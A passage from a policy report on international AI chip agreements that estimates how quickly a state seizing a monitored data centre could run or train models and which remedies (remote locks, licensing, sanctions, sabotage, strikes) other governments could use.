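Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could use that last requirement. They could have the chips wired in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that a running model produces, but not the much larger flow of data that training across groups requires. Scher and Thiergart propose this to verify that a data centre is not training a large model, but it would also lengthen the breakout time, because a host that seized the site would have to rebuild the network before a large training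 run. The rebuilding time would depend on the networking equipment at hand, which inspectors could count just as they count chips.

No state has ever tried any of this. The times below are rough judgements, and they assume that the state prepared before the seizure.

| Use of the site | Needed besides chips and power | Earliest start | Time to a useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a stored model | Weights, software, operators | Hours | Almost none |
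| Train a stored model further | Weights, examples or tasks, training software, specialists | Days to weeks | Hours to weeks |
| Train a new frontier model | Large dataset, tested code, experienced team, trial runs | Weeks to months | Weeks to more than a year |

### The length of a training run

The time for a single training run is

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *p* × *u*)

with *C* in FLOP, *N* chips, *p* the top speed of each and *u* the fraction of it that the operators achieve. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. With 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes

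10²⁴ / (100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 10,100 seconds, or 2.8 hours.

Scher and colleagues make the same assumptions about precision and utilisation when they estimate training costs. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, each duration in the next table would be two and a half times as long.

| Size of the run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (draft agreement's cap on further training) | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
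| 10²⁴ FLOP (its cap on new models) | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B) | 5.8 days | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (xAI's Grok 4) | 1.6 years | 58 days | 5.8 days |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (five times Grok 4) | 8 years | 9.6 months | 29 days |

The figures for a million chips are the least certain, because larger clusters lose more time to communication and broken parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts, so a million would draw about a gigawatt, as only the very largest data centres do. Epoch AI estimates that all of OpenAI's data centres together hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million chips. Epoch expects no site to be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, according to posts collected under the title *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42%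 of problems*.

Grok 4 is the largest training run on Epoch AI's public list. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the last row shows the size of a run on that trend a year after Grok 4. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, and some may already have done larger runs. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first notable model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be about 30 by the start of 2027.

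With 100,000 seized chips, a state could break the draft agreement's main cap on the first afternoon. To get something other countries lacked, however, it would have to outdo the best models that existed when the cap took effect (the last two rows of the table). With a low cap, other governments would therefore have proof of a violation weeks or months before the most dangerous result, but they would have to decide how to react while the violation had done no visible harm.

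### Trial runs and failed ideas

The formula covers only the final training run, which is a small part of the work. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for less than half of the computation that OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each used for research and development. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and other research. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they prepared to sell shares. The OpenAI figure is less direct, because Epoch AI combined reports of the company's total spending in 2024 with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train.

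Experiments use so much computation partly because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Epoch AI gives this as a reason developers with few chips struggle to keep up. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained the purpose of such tests in a podcast that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". A developer commits to a long and costly run only after these tests.

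If the final run uses a tenth of a project's compute, for example, a project whose final run matches Grok 4's would need 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. That would take about 585 days on 100,000 H100s, compared with 58 for the final run alone. A state with staff who already know a successful method could skip many of the experiments. But under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, its largest lawful experiment would be one five-hundredth the size of Grok 4's run, so it would have to do the most informative experiments after the seizure, or secretly before it.

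Even a very large training run can produce a disappointing model. According to Transformer, Grok 4's initial training used more data than any earlier model's, but it did not do markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had made.

Research also speeds up less than a single training run when chips are added. In a mathematical model of an AI pause, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that four times the computation only doubles the pace of research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that ten times the computation would make progress about five times as fast once AI systems do the research themselves. A 585-day project on 100,000 chips would then take these times on a million:

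- 58 days if all the work sped up like a final training run
- 117 days at the AI Futures Project's rate
- 185 days at Gan's rate

These rates suggest that the table of training runs understates the breakout time for a new frontier model, especially for the largest sites, although none of them measures what a government with seized chips could do.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce *C*. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a state with 100,000 H100s that needed 58 days to match Grok 4 would need 19 days after one year and less than a week after two.

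Progress can come in sudden jumps that averages don't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Another invention with the same effect would immediately cut the 58 days to eight, and other governments might not know about it.

The same trend limits how long a run is worth doing. If requirements fall threefold each year, any run longer than about 11 months would finish sooner if the operators first waited for better algorithms. With 10,000 H100s, a state that waited about six months before starting a run like Grok 4's would finish two months earlier than one that started at once. The eight years in the table's last row would shrink to a little under three. Epoch AI has used similar reasoning, along with trends in chip prices and budgets, to estimate the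 longest sensible training run. A state that expected sanctions or an attack might start at once anyway.

The draft agreement would ban research into better algorithms to keep breakout times from falling like this. The ban would help only as long as researchers obeyed it, and governments would have trouble judging how much progress had occurred in secret.

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that companies could keep inventing algorithms under the deal but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms that day, so its breakout time would be shorter than an estimate based on the permitted ones.

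### More and faster chips

Breakout times also fall if states keep adding chips while an agreement is in force. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026 reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also notes that the supply has recently grown faster than individual training runs. Large sites therefore have more capacity to spare for any one run.

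Plan A would pause most software progress from about 2030 but let countries keep building data centres, which Forethought, a research organisation, considers the plan's main weakness. On the plan's figures, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033. If the deal then collapsed and AI systems began to improve their successors without human help, progress that would have taken a year might take two weeks. This depends on several uncertain steps, above all whether AI systems can drive such rapid progress, which nobody has observed. Forethought leans towards limiting chips and data centres first and letting software improve slowly, though it is unsure which approach is safer.

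In Gan's model, breakout takes longer. Two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other, and their computing power continues to double every six months. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the other's level. If it waits a year, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, 5.74, although the gap has not changed. A rule requiring violations to be detected within a year would therefore be just adequate at the start of the pause. If a violation began a year into the pause, inspectors who found it after ten months would satisfy the rule, but the country would already have caught up.

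Gan requires the detection delay plus the time to restart the other country's programme to be shorter than this catch-up time. This is another form of the condition that warning time must exceed response time. An open seizure would leave nearly the whole catch-up time for a response. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the decline is more informative than the exact months. Gan also points out that catching up may not be decisive, because in the same scenario the country that was ahead still reaches the final level of capability first after it restarts.

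### What other states would see

On the day of a seizure, other governments would have the register of the site's chips and the inspectors' reports on what those chips had been doing. What they learned afterwards would mostly show that the site was still operating under the host's control, with much less evidence of what the chips were computing.

| Signal | When others would notice | Evidence of a seizure | Evidence of what the chips compute |
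|---|---|---|---|
| The host refuses or expels inspectors | At once | Very strong | None |
| Cameras and chips stop reporting | Within minutes | Weak alone, because faults look the same | None |
| Electricity use changes | Within minutes while the meters report, later by indirect estimate | Strong if the site was supposed to be off | Whether the chips are busy |
| Satellite and thermal images change | Hours to days | Guards, vehicles or building work | Whether the cooling runs |
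| AI specialists move or disappear from view | Days to months, possibly before the seizure | Weak alone | A hint of the purpose |
| The state shows or uses a new model | After training | Strong | Strong, but late |

The United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board (2025) says in a brief that large-scale computation is detectable because it needs so much physical equipment. Other states could therefore probably find a large data centre, but they could not tell from its equipment which model was running inside. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, chiefly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. In a seizure, other states would already know where the site was and would only need satellites to watch it. If trucks left the site, the images might not show whether they carried chips, just as images could not show what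 vehicles carried into the tunnels at Isfahan.

Satellite images can reveal errors in official accounts of a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and finds that the two do not always match. If the host expanded the cooling or power equipment after a seizure, that would suggest it planned to stay at the site and add chips.

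Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would find it difficult to tell training from ordinary use by measures such as electricity consumption if a capable government tried to mislead them. Temporary access to the operators' code might make this feasible, because inspectors could learn what each kind of work looks like. After a seizure, they would have neither the code nor their own meters.

Other states may learn more from who is working at the site. Running a stored model takes only a small staff, while a frontier training run needs experienced specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for the research their proposed agreement would restrict. Intelligence services could notice if many of a country's best-known experts left their jobs at once, though a government might also gather them for lawful work.

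Without inspectors, other states could calculate an upper limit on how much computation the host had done. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform at most about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day at 50% utilisation. After ten days the limit would be 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well short of Grok 4's final run. The limit would be too low if the host had added chips that were not on the register, or had trained much of the model before the seizure. In 2003 governments could make a similar estimate from the number of fuel rods at Yongbyon, but they disagreed for months about whether North Korea had reprocessed them.

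Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitored sites. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips under control, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computation. Their last resort for monitored chips is to cut the site's power at a single point, but the host would control that point after a seizure. Their analysis also leaves out sovereignty, which is the main issue when a host seizes a site.

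### Outages and false alarms

Cameras break, cables fail and storms cut the power, so an inspecting body would regularly lose contact with sites that nobody had seized. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 500 declared sites and that the cameras at each one stop transmitting twice a year. If each outage triggered an alarm, the inspecting body would receive 1,000 alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If states seized one site every ten years, only about one alarm in 10,000 would come from a seizure.

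A second, independent signal would help a lot. If the chips also sent their own reports, and these failed as often and for as long as the cameras do, both would be silent at the same site by chance only about twice a year. But failures are often not independent. A power cut can silence the cameras and the chips together, and it also makes the site look cold on thermal images.

Inspectors could settle most of these cases by visiting, but the draft agreement allows a journey of up to 12 hours from a major airport. If the nearest team took that long, 100,000 H100s could meanwhile perform more than four times the computation permitted by the main cap. The delay would matter little if the host were training a new frontier model, which takes weeks at best. It would matter more if the site held a dangerous model that the host could run at once.

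A government could blame an accident for dark cameras. It would have more trouble explaining why armed guards turned inspectors away at the gate, though it could claim that it was protecting them from a fire or an attack. Iran has cited the strikes on its nuclear sites to justify refusing inspections, and the danger there was real. An agreement could set a deadline for restoring access after an emergency, so that missing it would itself count as a breach. This would leave less room for argument, but a state with a real emergency might sometimes miss the deadline.

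### Chips compared with plutonium

AI chips have more in common with North Korea's reprocessing plant than with its fuel rods, because they are machines, whereas the plutonium at Yongbyon was dangerous as a material. The closest counterpart to separated plutonium is the set of model weights that the chips produce.

| | Plutonium in spent fuel | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion before use | Chemical separation and metalworking, one to three months by the IAEA's estimate | None, though training takes time |
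| Signs of the work | Movement of radioactive fuel, krypton-85 gas | Electricity use and heat, much as in lawful operation |
| Finished product | Radioactive metal | A computer file |
| Proof that it works | A nuclear test, which other states can detect | Tests of the model, which can stay private |
| Copies | Each weapon needs more plutonium | Anyone with the file can copy it at almost no cost |
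| Limit on output | The amount of plutonium | Time, power and the life of the chips |

Seized chips need no conversion, so they can be used sooner than seized nuclear material, but only to run or adapt an existing model. Training a new frontier model on 100,000 H100s would take 58 days for the final run alone, which is within the range the IAEA gives for turning spent fuel into weapon components. With the experiments included, the chips might well be slower. They would also depend on their site throughout that time because they need about as much electricity as a town, whereas North Korea could carry its separated plutonium away in small containers.

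The finished model would be harder to detect than a bomb, because a set of weights gives off nothing sensors could pick up. A government that wanted to impress others could let them put questions to its model, which would be easier to judge than the jar of metal North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker in 2004. A government that wanted to use the model quietly, for example to find weaknesses in foreign computer systems, would have good reason to keep it secret, and other states might then learn of it only from its effects.

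The greatest difference is that a trained model can be copied, whereas plutonium used in one weapon leaves less for others. A state could store copies of its model in many places and run as many at once as its chips allowed. Forethought warns that a state could also move weights and research results out of a data centre before others destroyed it, and so keep its lead in the race to rebuild. Each copy would still need chips, but far fewer than it took to train the model. Developers save intermediate versions during a long training run, so a state could have a version worth copying well before training was complete.

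## What other states could do after a seizure

With 100,000 seized H100s, a government could run a stored model within hours, but training a new one like Grok 4 would take from two months to more than a year and a half. Other governments have remedies that take anywhere from minutes to years to work. The times below are rough judgements, measured from the decision to act.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | What it needs beforehand |
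|---|---|---|
| Disabling the chips remotely | Minutes | Reliable locks in the chips and a rule on who may use them |
| Refusing to renew the chips' licences | Up to the length of a licence | Chips that stop without a licence |
| Military attack | Hours to days | Forces within range |
| Sabotage | Days to months | Access prepared in secret |
| Sanctions | Weeks to years | Preferably an agreed list of measures |
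| Security Council action | Days to never | No veto from a permanent member |
| Cutting off parts, software and new chips | Months to years | Control over the main suppliers |

Most governments would want to try peaceful remedies before force, but these remedies are slow unless governments can switch the chips off remotely.

### Remote locks

A remote lock would keep a seized chip from working until someone outside the host state unlocked it. This would be the fastest remedy, but Scher and colleagues would not rely on any lock in current chips.

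Scher and colleagues take their estimate of two to five years for developing better mechanisms from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The report estimates that less secure versions that might still work could be ready within months. Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress by late 2025, so they started the two to five years from then. They expect that adding the mechanisms to existing chips would take another one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. Reliable locks would therefore be in widespread use between about late 2028 and late 2032.

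Even this estimate may be optimistic for a seizure, because it assumes an adversary that might tamper with the chips in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. A host that has openly expelled inspectors has already accepted those consequences. Scher and Thiergart say chips would probably need hardening during manufacture, and warn that mechanisms able to resist adversaries "may be difficult to design". An imperfect lock could still help, since one that held for two months would delay breakout by two months.

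### American chip legislation

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on chip security, is designed to catch smugglers. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House of Representatives in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a prohibited country. It could be software that checks the chip's location or a regular inspection of the buyer's site. The amendment expressly does not direct the department to require a kill switch, and it exempts chips in the United States.

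Such a law would do little to stop a host state, because chips in a seized data centre stay where their owners reported them. But it would help other governments estimate the breakout time, since the department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology.

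Even location tracking has met opposition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that the required mechanisms could make chips easier to attack. It also notes that the bill it examined told officials to study further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, replies that the checks could not disable a chip, which would keep working normally even if moved to another country.

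That reply doesn't apply to a real kill switch, whose purpose is to stop the chip. Anyone who gained control of the switch, such as a hostile intelligence service, could shut down every data centre it covered, including those that hospitals or armed forces depended on. Designers could reduce this danger by making the shutdown temporary, giving each site its own key, or requiring several governments to approve it. But a temporary shutdown might end before the dispute did, and a switch that needs several approvals would be slower to use.

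### Mutual kill switches and shared licences

Scher and colleagues left mutual kill switches out of their draft agreement but describe how they might work. American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's large chip clusters, and either government could permanently shut off the other's chips.

The switch's permanent effect is a weakness because, in a crisis over Taiwan, for example, each government might fear losing its chips first and be tempted to use its switch before the other did. A switch that suspended the chips for a few weeks would create less of this pressure and still interrupt a training run.

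The draft lists remote deactivation among the methods its technical body may adopt. But the Executive Council would control deactivation, so the United States and China could each veto its use against their own chips.

Under shared licensing, manufacturers would build new chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments. If a country withdrew from the agreement, the others could stop approving its licences. This would avoid much of the delay of 2003, because the chips would stop working unless governments agreed to keep them running.

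The host could keep using the chips until the current licence ran out. The table shows the most that 100,000 H100s could do in that time at 50% utilisation.

| Time left on the licence | Computation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 10²⁴ FLOP | The draft agreement's cap on new models |
| 7 days | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 12% of Grok 4's training run |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About half of Grok 4's training run |
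| 90 days | 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About one and a half times Grok 4's training run |

A one-week licence would stop the training of a new frontier model well before it was finished, but it would not stop a state from running a dangerous model already on the site. Licences lasting a few hours would limit that too, but then any failure of the licensing system could quickly shut down lawful data centres around the world.

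Governments could also abuse their power to refuse a licence. Suppose three governments must all approve each site, and each has an independent 5% chance every year of refusing for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as a trade dispute. A law-abiding site would then lose its licence in about 14% of years. Requiring two refusals to stop a site would cut this to under 1%. But if one of the three governments was a close ally of a host that had seized its chips, both of the others would have to refuse to stop the site.

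### The Gulf chip deals

A third option is to place important data centres in other countries. If a party left the agreement, the country hosting its chips could confiscate or destroy them. This would protect the other parties from the chips' owner, but the host could seize the chips for itself.

American companies already face a version of this risk in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States announced large chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. One fifth would go to the Emirati AI company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. A planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could eventually hold 2.5 million of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

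Just Security could not establish from the announcements how much say the American government would have over the chips' use, who could access them remotely, or what the penalties for violations would be. It warned that if AI became important enough, the Gulf states might "even try to seize control of the chips". It suggested that the American government might be especially worried if G42 owned the whole campus and American companies only rented their parts of it.

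In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The processors were enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. On 14 July 2026 the department lifted its restrictions on chip exports to the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says G42 can now buy chips without the earlier security conditions, and the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give the American government more oversight of the company.

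Some governments hope to solve the control problem by law. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises* describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", in which foreign governments and companies would keep their data and systems under their own national laws. This would make a seizure more clearly unlawful but would not physically stop one, because the host would still control the surrounding territory.

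The export rules gave the United States the most leverage before the chips arrived. It could refuse the next shipment, but it could not use an export licence to take back chips already in Abu Dhabi. Each delivery therefore strengthens the host's bargaining position, unless the host expects to need many more chips.

### Cutting off supplies

A cut-off of AI chips would be easy to order because so few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential type of production machine. The governments with influence over these companies could stop most new deliveries without a United Nations vote.

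*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" to organise such refusals. Its members would restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The United States has also acted unilaterally. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other South-East Asian countries, where Chinese companies had been using data centres to train models.

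Other states could also gain leverage by restricting maintenance. Under the Match Act, another bill that congressional leaders added to the defence package, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted chip-making machines. An earlier version would have banned this work outright. Such a ban would affect a host with its own chip factories sooner than one that had only seized finished chips.

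China could help a host evade a cut-off, though in 2025 it had few chips to spare. Public reports suggested its largest chipmaker would produce about 400,000 Huawei AI chips that year, probably fewer than China wanted. The first planned installation of these chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000.

The main weakness of a cut-off is that the seized chips would keep working. If 10% of them failed each year and the host could not replace any, about 98% would still work after 58 days, the length of a final training run the size of Grok 4's. About 84% would still work after 585 days, which is long enough to run the experiments as well. Even if 25% failed each year, 63% would last that long. Networking and cooling equipment would also fail, but the host could repair one section of the site with parts from another. Losing software updates would be inconvenient, but installed programs would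 still run.

### Russia's leased aircraft

Russian airlines have tested how long seized equipment can keep working without its makers' support. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned exports of aircraft and spare parts to Russia and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts there. Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts and technical support. In March, President Vladimir Putin signed a law that let airlines add foreign-owned aircraft to the Russian register, and they kept more than 400 leased aircraft worth roughly $10 billion.

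Most of these aircraft kept flying within Russia. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 111 million in 2024, according to official Russian figures. The airlines took parts from grounded aircraft and bought other parts through intermediaries abroad, but they had to ground some newer Airbus jets because they could not get the engines overhauled. The leasing companies later recovered much of their money through settlements and insurance claims, but they got few aircraft back apart from those that had been outside Russia when the leases ended.

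This suggests that cutting off support reduces the use of seized equipment over several years. A compute breakout could be over long before then. A chip operator can also tolerate more failures than an airline, because a broken chip does not endanger passengers.

Other differences seem to favour the chips' owners. Airliners can fly for decades, but AI chips are typically useful for only a few years. Russia already had many aircraft mechanics, many similar aircraft to strip for parts, and trading partners willing to help. A small state with one large data centre might have none of these advantages. The aircraft also had no remote lock, so the Russian case provides no evidence about whether one would work.

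### Sanctions and the Security Council

Broader sanctions could freeze the host's foreign assets, restrict its trade and stop its officials from travelling. Finke expects such material penalties to have only a minor effect on great powers. If the members of an AI agreement cannot shut down each other's chips, he thinks a damaged reputation would be the main penalty for breaking it. A good reputation would matter most if countries with and without advanced AI still gained a lot from trading with each other, but he is unsure that they would.

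Sanctions would probably work better as a threat than as a way to interrupt a training run. Even the snapback procedure used against Iran took 30 days. By then the host could be halfway through a run like Grok 4's, and the sanctions would only be starting to affect its economy. Governments could save some time by agreeing on penalties before any seizure, but they would still have to enforce them against a valuable trading partner.

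The Security Council could make sanctions binding on every country, unless the host was a permanent member or was protected by one. The Council failed even to criticise North Korea in 2003, though the material was plutonium and the purpose was fairly clear. A host that seized AI chips could say they were for medical research, and nobody outside could quickly disprove this.

### Protective Actions

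Scher and colleagues try to avoid this delay by authorising individual states to act. Under Article XII of their draft, any member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a government is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, travel bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

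The article sets several limits:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must minimise harm to civilians wherever practical.
- The acting state may not use it to annex territory or change a government.
- The state must publish its reasons and targets and say what would make it stop. It may delay this statement for security reasons.
- It must stop once the forbidden work has ended, or once the host has surrendered or destroyed the chips.
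- The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and may call for sanctions if the action was unjustified.

In return, the other members promise not to treat a lawful Protective Action as aggression or to retaliate. Scher and colleagues believe that stating all this openly would make the threat clearer and help prevent its abuse. Many existing agreements leave the possibility of force unstated.

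Most members have only weak protection against abuse. The United States or China could attack a third country's data centre and then veto a finding against itself. A powerful state could also exaggerate the evidence to destroy a commercial rival's chips. But requiring the Council's approval in advance would let the United States or China use its veto to protect a friendly host.

The legal basis is also disputable. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, though Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require action before any attack. Only states that joined the agreement would have accepted this argument. The Charter also takes precedence over other treaties, so an AI agreement could not by itself make an unlawful strike lawful.

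### Mutual sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could restrain the leading countries. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would have less reason to try to dominate the others through AI because it would expect them to disrupt its project, for example by corrupting the model or interfering with the data centre's cooling.

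They say that governments would have to maintain this balance deliberately, as nuclear powers did with arms control treaties. They recommend making the likely steps of escalation clear, letting rivals observe each other's projects, and keeping chips from smugglers. They also suggest building large data centres in remote areas, so that an attack would threaten fewer people. Scher and colleagues do not require remote sites in their draft, partly because they think others could usually shut down a data centre without much harm to its surroundings.

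Critics doubt that the threat of sabotaging AI projects would deter rivals as reliably as nuclear weapons do. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a government may not know how close a rival's AI project is to a dangerous result, so it may act too early or too late. Sabotage may also do no more than delay a project if its developers have kept copies of their work. The threat of sabotage gives each country a reason to hide its data centres or put them underground, and to strike first while its rival's data centres are still exposed.

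*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also warns that without early agreements, countries may be unable to trust each other not to run undetectable AI projects. It asks whether governments could ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and whether a period of deterrence by sabotage could lead to a coordinated "Off Switch" for AI development.

Some of these objections are weaker when a host seizes a declared facility. Other governments already know where the chips are, and the expulsion of inspectors is a clear signal to act. But sabotage takes time to prepare, so they would need to have gained access to the site's systems before the seizure. The host might discover that access and cite it as a reason to expel the inspectors.

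### The attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026

A military attack could stop the seized chips from running within days. Data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among the first targets of Iranian drones and missiles in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening the large new campus in Abu Dhabi. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain.

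Just Security reported in July that Amazon's cloud servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March. An interruption of more than four months would be about twice as long as the final training run of a model like Grok 4 on 100,000 H100s. Just Security did not report how much of the equipment was destroyed, and damaged power supplies or reluctance to reopen during a war may have caused some of the delay. Iran was trying to pressure the United States, not to stop a particular training run, so a more focused attack might have had a different result.

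The attacks show that data centres are hard to protect, and that countries keep building them even while under attack. Satellite images suggested that work on the Abu Dhabi campus was continuing. To estimate the war's cost, Just Security assumed a six-month construction delay and a 10% increase in building costs, excluding computer equipment. Even on these fairly cautious assumptions, a new data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

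A government considering a strike on seized chips would face problems that did not arise in Iran's case. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would be worth more than $3 billion, and many might belong to the attacking country's companies. Citizens of the attacking country might still be working at the site. The host country might retaliate, or its allies might join the fighting.

The attackers would also have to act before the host copied a useful model to another location. If the host was training a new frontier model, the attackers might have several weeks. If it had seized a dangerous finished model, even an attack on the first day could be too late. An attack would probably also end any remaining cooperation with inspectors, as the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites did.

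### A small host that depends on imports

A small state that imports its chips and much of its expertise would be the most vulnerable to outside pressure. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of AI specialists in the UAE were educated there, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. If many foreign specialists left after a seizure, the government might struggle to train a frontier model. The effect could be felt within days, much sooner than that of a shortage of spare parts. Losing the specialists would matter less if the government only wanted to run a stored model.

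Other governments could threaten a small host country with sanctions or force at less risk than if they confronted a major power. But some small countries have leverage. CSIS expects American companies to rely increasingly on Gulf energy and money while the Gulf states rely on American technology. The Gulf states have also promised large investments in the United States, and the US government would have to accept losing some of that money if it wanted to punish them.

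Such a host might seize the chips only if it expected another supplier or a powerful friend to replace what it lost. If the main chip-making countries publicly promised beforehand to refuse future sales, the promise would therefore do more to deter a seizure than the refusal would do to slow the host down afterwards.

### An ally with foreign-owned sites

If an ally took over an American company's data centre, the dispute might begin in court. Governments can often requisition private property in an emergency. Scher and colleagues point out that the American government could use its constitutional power to take property, with compensation, to gather chips in monitored sites. An ally could offer to pay for the chips and insist that it had broken no law. Other governments might then lose weeks deciding whether this was a compulsory purchase or a breach of the AI agreement.

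The foreign owner might be able to respond faster than its government. If it still managed the site's software from abroad, it could delete models or stop the service before the host took full control. An agreement could require owners to practise this, as operators of other dangerous plants practise emergency shutdowns. But the owner would have to act without being certain that a seizure was under way, and a mistaken shutdown could harm customers in several countries.

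An American attack on an ally's data centre is hard to imagine, and the ally would know this. The United States could withhold new chips or intelligence, but doing so would damage an alliance it needed for other purposes. If the ally seized the site because it feared losing access to American AI services, a guarantee of continued access might persuade it to return the site.

### The United States or China

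The United States and China would be the hardest hosts to stop because other countries would rely on them to enforce the agreement. Both have nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto, and together they have most of the world's AI computing power. In a March 2025 dataset of large AI systems, Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and these shares may have changed as China and the Gulf states added chips.

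Neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other's data centres. Cutting off chip supplies would hurt China more, but China makes some AI chips of its own and would still have those it had already bought. The United States depends on Taiwan to manufacture most of its advanced chips, and China could threaten that supply only by risking a war.

The remaining response would be to restart AI development and try to match the country that broke out. At 2025 shares, this would protect the United States much better than it would protect China, because the United States had about five times as much computing power. If each used the same fraction of its chips equally well, a training run that took China 58 days would take the United States about 12, while one that took the United States 58 days would take China about 290.

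China would have a stronger reason to demand remote locks or shared licences for American chips. To agree, the United States would have to accept that a rival could interrupt its most important data centres, including some that its armed forces might use. Current American legislation does not even apply location checks to chips at home.
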